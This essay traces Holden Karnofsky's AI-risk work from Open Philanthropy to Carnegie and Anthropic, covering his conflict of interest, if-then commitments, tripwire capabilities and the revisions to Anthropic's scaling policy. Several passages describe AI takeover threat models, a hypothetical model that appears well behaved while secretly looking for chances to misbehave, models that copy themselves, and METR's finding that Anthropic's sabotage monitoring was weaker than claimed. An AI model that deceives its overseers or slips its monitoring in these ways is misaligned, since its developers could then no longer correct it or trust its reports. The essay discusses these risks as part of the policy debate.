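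Another reader worried that Open Philanthropy would spend less on the long-run future under Berger, who was thought to favour global health. Moskovitz called that an oversimplification and expected spending on existential risks to rise. He believed Open Philanthropy was underfunding that work, partly because another large funder had collapsed and partly because he now expected advanced AI sooner. AI funding did rise, so Karnofsky's absence doesn't seem to have reduced the field's funding. It is much harder to say whether he would have spent the money better than his successors.

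### The conflict of interest

Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, was president and co-founder of Anthropic and had worked at OpenAI. She owned equity in both companies, and he was now proposing to help write rules for them. A commenter, Ofer, asked how he would handle this conflict of interest, and warned that AI companies could easily end up with self-regulation designed mostly to look helpful and keep governments away. Ofer thought a conflict of interest would influence such decisions mainly through bias and self-deception.

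Karnofsky answered on 22 March 2023 that his wife had made a non-binding pledge to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He said he regularly opened meetings by disclosing the conflict of interest if he wasn't sure the other person knew about it. He might end up only advising on standards, with no formal powers, or might decide he couldn't work in the area at all. For now he was exploring options and giving advice, which he thought was appropriate because employees of AI companies would also be giving advice and had a more direct conflict than his. When the subject came up again under a later post, he edited the post to mention the equity explicitly but declined to give the amount. He added that he didn't mean to suggest his views were unaffected by the conflict.

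### A playbook

On 6 June 2023, while on leave, Karnofsky posted *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He called it a playbook rather than a plan because "plan" suggests that people will fail unless they meet several difficult goals. He thought humanity had some chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the people worried about it made little further progress. He proposed four lines of action, and thought each could improve the odds even if people neglected the others.

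Modest progress in alignment research might be enough to align the first systems of roughly human ability, which could then do more of the research themselves. A single convincing demonstration could also help, for example if researchers looked inside a system that seemed to have become well behaved and found that it was checking every situation for a chance to misbehave in secret. One objection is that AI could go far beyond human ability before anyone had time to use its help. Karnofsky found that plausible but had seen no reason to put its probability above 50%.

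Standards and monitoring would put pressure on the companies. Several of them might promise not to deploy or greatly scale up any model that could copy itself and survive on its own, unless they could give strong assurances that it was secure and aligned. A company that refused might then have trouble attracting staff and customers. When governments decided to regulate, they might hire people who had worked on the voluntary scheme and copy its rules, and the United States might enforce those rules abroad with sanctions or cyberattacks. Karnofsky granted that companies could game such a standard, and that it might slow careful companies while others overtook them. But he thought even a weak standard would make it more awkward and difficult to release a model that nobody could show to be safe.

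He considered helping an AI company the trickiest of the four, with the most potential for harm. A successful and careful company could pay for safety research and develop good practices for others to copy. If it got several months ahead, it could use its AI systems to work on safety. He argued that it needn't speed up the field much, as long as it released nothing more advanced than its competitors had. But its leaders could always say they had to move fast now to stay relevant and do good later, and he knew of no failsafe way to decide whom to trust. His conflict of interest matters most here, because Anthropic's founders wanted to build this kind of company.

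The fourth line of action was information security. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without paying to train it. Karnofsky argued that a few very good security specialists could make theft slow and unreliable, even for a determined government, which some people thought was hopeless to defend against. He said a delay of even a few months could matter a great deal.

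He had already given companies more specific advice in the Cold Takes post *What AI companies can do today to help*. He suggested that they avoid flashy demonstrations and adopt legal structures that would let them put humanity ahead of profit. He also wanted them to say in advance how they would decide when a model was too dangerous to keep building. He thought these commitments should generally be non-binding, because nobody can predict the future in enough detail to write good binding ones.

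### A new title, and the question of a pause

Karnofsky never returned as co-CEO. On 27 July 2023 Berger permanently became sole CEO, and Karnofsky became Director of AI Strategy. Karnofsky had said earlier that he would join or start another organisation if he went into AI safety full-time. But in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) explained that he didn't yet want to, and that he thought Open Philanthropy was the best place for him to do the work for now.

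Emily Oehlsen took over Berger's old portfolio at once, but finding someone to take over Karnofsky's took longer. Berger hired Howie Lempel, who had led Open Philanthropy's first work on global catastrophic risks in 2014 and later ran 80,000 Hours. In early 2024 Lempel became interim managing director for catastrophic risks, a role parallel to Oehlsen's, according to Berger's *Introducing Open Philanthropy’s New Leadership Team*. Claire Zabel continued to oversee the biosecurity team.

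Karnofsky was helping to promote responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies commit to pausing if their models become too dangerous for the protections they have. People asked whether he would prefer an immediate pause. Karnofsky (2023) answered in *We're Not Ready*, published on 27 October, that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now. He saw a more than 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within a few years, too soon for adequate protections. If it arrived on roughly the current path, he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90%, which he summarized as above 10%.

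He wanted a global pause, backed by regulation, on general improvements in AI, on new algorithms that made them possible, and on production of the most useful chips. The pause might last for decades, perhaps with small steps forward in between. He hadn't held this view a few years earlier. He now thought researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and that it was hard to rule out a catastrophe from models only modestly larger.

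He was much less sure about a partial pause. If governments banned large training runs but let chips and algorithms keep improving, progress might be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He thought a moratorium passed by the US Congress with broad public support would probably still be good, because it would show other countries how serious the threat was. He thought a pause by executive order would probably be bad if the next president was likely to overturn it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

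Karnofsky thought scaling policies were a good compromise, because people who considered the danger remote could still agree that certain discoveries would justify stopping. He also said that the policies were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for a pause. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, doubted that this support would survive a ban on chip production, which might effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia. Greenblatt's doubt is a fair reply to Miller, but it is also a problem for the pause that Karnofsky preferred.

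### The move to Carnegie

Another reader, Greg Colbourn, told Karnofsky that he had "a huge amount of clout" over hundreds of millions of dollars of Open Philanthropy's money, although Karnofsky had stopped running the organisation three months earlier. Karnofsky gave this sort of confusion as his reason for leaving altogether on 29 April 2024, when he became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. Berger had already been sole CEO for nine months, so the departure did not change who ran Open Philanthropy.

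In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that his work no longer involved much grantmaking, and that it was a significant problem if people thought it did. He wanted to get away from the power dynamics of philanthropy. He also thought Open Philanthropy would benefit if his role in its funding decisions were less ambiguous, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company. He stayed on its board, at least for the time being. Carnegie appealed to him partly because its people knew international affairs and were well outside his usual network, and he wanted support for this work to come from beyond the existing AI-risk community too.

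The move separated him from Open Philanthropy's grants, but his financial interest in AI companies remained. Adam Scholl, a commenter, found the conflict more alarming now that Karnofsky might influence national policy, and guessed that Karnofsky was among the ten or so people who would personally lose the most from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky replied on 13 May 2024 that his wife had no immediate plan to give up all her equity. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial about her company even if she owned none of it. He added that at Carnegie he would have no authority over grants, and that he had said publicly he would pause AI development if he could.

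He also believed that nearly everything he advocated would lower the equity's value, if it had any effect. That is plausible for a pause but less clear for voluntary standards, which could protect a company's value if they led governments not to impose stricter rules, as Ofer had warned the year before.

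## What has he argued since, and why did he loosen the commitments he had promoted?

The standards Karnofsky worked on in 2023 became responsible scaling policies, which set the protections a company needs according to what its models can do. He developed the idea with METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the first public statement of the idea, credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and thanks Karnofsky for help with framing and language.

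Karnofsky later said he had three goals. He wanted a forcing function, meaning a public goal that a company works hard to meet because missing it would hurt or embarrass the company. He wanted companies to try out practices that governments could later require. And he wanted the testing to create common knowledge of how dangerous AI was becoming. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's publications at the time only partly support this. METR listed willingness to pause among the five components of a good policy, but it also suggested an exception for a company whose rivals were pressing ahead dangerously. Such a company could continue if it had exhausted other ways to stop them and told its staff, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe.

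Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with inspiring the approach. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

### From capability to safeguard

At Carnegie, Karnofsky explained the idea to people outside the field in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He defined an if-then commitment as a promise that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, with delays if necessary, and he worked through one example in detail.

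The capability, which he called a tripwire, was advising someone as well as a human expert could on making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagined a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model would cross the tripwire if its advice gave that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

The ideal test would compare people with and without the model, but running it would require making weapons. Researchers could instead give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. They could also have a human expert play the AI over a messaging app to learn which steps people need help with. In practice, companies mostly asked models questions about chemistry and biology. Those tests are much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may not be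 dangerous either.

Companies also need a margin for error. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and to set its tests to give warning while models were still about a sixfold increase away from the real danger. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its log of policy changes that it found a year later that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish that margin.

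If a model crossed the tripwire, the company could deploy it only where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get the advice, and would have to store the weights where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal them. A company that couldn't do both shouldn't deploy or even keep the model. Karnofsky thought this would probably mean pausing development at the first warning signs. He didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, but he hoped governments could start writing regulations based on those promises in as little as two years.

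Companies had mostly published their tripwires without explaining how they chose them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looked for capabilities with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He proposed six:

- helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a modestly funded state weapons programme match a team of top experts
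- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery of serious software flaws
- making professional persuasion far cheaper for each mind changed
- automating AI research

Karnofsky thought the case for the two cyber tripwires was probably weaker than the case for some of the others. Automated research worried him because many other dangers could quickly follow from it. The top teams had a few hundred researchers each at most, and AI that could replace them might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more.

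Karnofsky also warned that easy tests would become less useful as models improved, because a model passing them would neither reassure anyone nor clearly show danger. He suggested preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests that could in principle be run and used for key decisions. In one example, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Researchers could then design cheaper, more practical tests around these limit evals.

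Karnofsky didn't think companies could wait for a mature science of risk. His *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025) gives an example of how quickly AI has improved, using a set of science questions on which experts scored 65%. An AI reached 59.5% four months after the questions were published, and another beat the experts less than three months after that. His *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024) compares the existing commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and then improves. He suggested that critics should worry less about lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their policies.

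### The move to Anthropic

Karnofsky has said that he began spending a lot of time advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, which would be around September 2024, while he was at Carnegie. In his September paper and two December papers, he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He also thanked people at Anthropic for discussions. He discussed Anthropic's policy in all three papers but didn't mention advising the company. The September paper may have come out before the advising began, but the December papers almost certainly didn't. He should have told readers that he was helping with one of the policies he was describing, though the marriage he disclosed was the bigger conflict.

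He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy. That October he and three others co-wrote a trial risk assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It found a very low but not negligible risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky gave roughly even odds of a good outcome. He considers small improvements worth having because he doesn't think disaster is nearly certain without dramatically better protections than companies are on course to adopt. He wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". If a careful company finds protections that do little harm to its business, others can copy them, and he has found lawmakers much more willing to require what companies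 already do.

He also denies that the AI race is a coordination problem, in which every company would rather slow down but can't rely on the others to do the same. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. That is a good reason not to pause alone, but it doesn't show whether those companies would accept a pause that applied to everyone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is closer to the view he rejects, since it attributes the company's change of approach to "a collective action problem".

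### What he saw from inside

Anthropic's original policy had numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out protections for increasingly dangerous models. Karnofsky's best evidence that the policy worked comes from ASL-3, which was meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 required strong resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.

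Researchers prioritised filters that screen requests and answers largely because the policy called for them. Engineers also had to run the filters cheaply, other staff had to deal with customers blocked by mistake, and partners offering the models on their own platforms had to use the filters too. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something very much like the policy, but he is much less sure that the result was worth the effort.

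The effect on security was mixed. Anthropic hired and built more, but concentrated on preventing theft of model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that it neglected duller work that would have protected against many kinds of attack. He had emphasised weight theft himself in his 2023 playbook, and he accepts some of the blame.

Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 security had to stop a sophisticated employee. On 14 May 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude such insiders. Karnofsky thinks the company would probably have met the easier standard even without the limits on data. The episode supports his argument that the old targets were badly chosen, but it also shows how easily a company can relax a target when it is due.

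The levels above ASL-3 were the main problem. People generally understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. So a finding that a model had reached a threshold could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capabilities or that protections were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

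An outsider can't easily check that. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an AI research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that particular threshold would have required Anthropic to write a safety case, but not to pause.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky's strongest argument for changing the policy is that the evidence about risk was inconclusive. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that the weapons risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests, while laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished.

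Karnofsky once imagined a single line that a company would reach early enough to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough to persuade the world to act. He now expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can't prove either that its AI is safe or that it is dangerous. He thinks that if Anthropic paused during that period, it would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

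Karnofsky is probably right that ambiguous evidence won't produce a global agreement. But the ambiguity is a much weaker reason for a company to go ahead, because it also means the company can't show that its models are safe.

### What version 3 changed

Karnofsky began pushing for a new policy in February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic, and led the work on it. Anthropic released version 3 of the policy on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped the company's promise to pause, regardless of what other companies did, whenever it couldn't keep the risk from its own models acceptably low.

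Karnofsky thought the old policy had tried to do three things at once: say what would make AI safe, assess the risk, and push the company to act. Version 3 separates them. Anthropic now recommends protections for the whole industry but promises less on its own account. The difference is clearest at the higher thresholds, as they stood in Anthropic's July 2026 text:

| If AI can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every leading developer |
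|---|---|---|
| help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more dangerous |
| replace the scarce experts needed to design new ones | extend that protection to more uses, and advise governments on detection | make the same case for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
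| automate or dramatically speed up AI research | research new security methods, log and analyse critical development work, and test its models' behaviour | make a strong case that neither top-tier states nor the company's own insiders could cause a catastrophe with the models |

Anthropic also sets out its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which it grades itself. Karnofsky wanted the goals to be ambitious but achievable, comparing them to a race in which you run faster by trying to beat your own best time than by trying to set a world record. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that assess both its public models and those only its staff use, and describe the current level of risk, whatever that level is.

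Anthropic must get an outside review of these reports only when its models become highly capable, a level it defines in terms of automating AI research. Karnofsky said the requirement should ideally start somewhat earlier, and that he and his colleagues set it later partly because they ran short of time. He also acknowledged that a company could meet the new rules with perfunctory reports and roadmaps. He is counting on outsiders to compare what companies publish, and on companies to do better work to avoid embarrassment.

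### The case against the change

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, and that they had urged him to hold Anthropic to it. Other critics argued that a promise to pause means little if the company can rewrite it when the time comes.

Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in such accounts, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, provides a very specific example. The company described its commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect", and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also describes the original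 policy as a commitment to pause. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression, but points out that the policy always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Some readers thought he had contradicted himself, because he had written in his September 2024 paper that Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing as needed. He replied that he had always expected these policies to work through government action, and had generally discussed escape clauses. The paper mostly supports him, because in it he suggested that a company might stop honouring its commitments if a rival without any was close to building more capable models. One critic of Anthropic's staff said this suggestion was enough to excuse Karnofsky personally. But Karnofsky didn't mention any such exception when he described Anthropic's promise to pause.

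METR's version of the exception was also more demanding than its replacement, because a company using it would have had to announce that its own work was unsafe. Under version 3, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, including how it compares with competitors and what it did to warn the public. Karnofsky doubts that a dramatic announcement would accomplish much in the grey zone.

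A commenter also objected that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its protections over time, not to remove the if-then promise that made the policy worth having, and said that many had relied on that promise, including in career decisions. Karnofsky answered that other projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed to revise only the details. His answer fits his December 2024 description of such policies as early drafts, although dropping the commitment to pause was a bigger change than any he discussed there.

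Critics also thought he was treating political will as something outside a company's control. They argued that Anthropic could help create it by announcing that a pause was possible and desirable. Karnofsky answered that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so falling behind would make Anthropic less persuasive, but this argument works only if the leader actually proposes one. Another commenter noted that the European Union's code of practice already calls for companies to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. This is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's claim that regulation hasn't come close to requiring a pause in any circumstances.

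One commenter was astonished that people had written so much about the decision without mentioning money, since Karnofsky stood to become extremely rich through his wife's shares. In 2024 he had argued that nearly everything he advocated would lower the shares' value, if it had any effect. That defence doesn't apply to version 3, which removed a promise that could have cost Anthropic a great deal. His reasons may still be good, but they need more outside scrutiny than they would if he had no stake.

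### How the new policy has fared

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. It also reported meeting two roadmap goals, though one was only to launch some security research projects and the other was to complete an internal report. Later that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

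Outside review had already started on a trial basis. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and published its assessment in March. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

In October 2026, METR published a review of that part of the report. METR agreed with "low" as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to pose a greater risk, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

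Karnofsky had hoped that assessments would become more honest once an unwelcome finding no longer forced a pause. In this case, Anthropic did raise its own risk rating and let METR see material that the public couldn't. But neither the higher rating nor METR's criticism requires the company to slow down.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Karnofsky's brother-in-law, has since asked governments to do more of this work. In September 2026, he called for a slowdown, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed laws in November that would require outside testing and let governments block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

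The September call is some evidence against Karnofsky's view of the race, because at least some of Anthropic's main rivals say they would slow down together. His doubts about political will have held up better. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". By early December, Congress had passed none of the main bills to regulate the most advanced AI.
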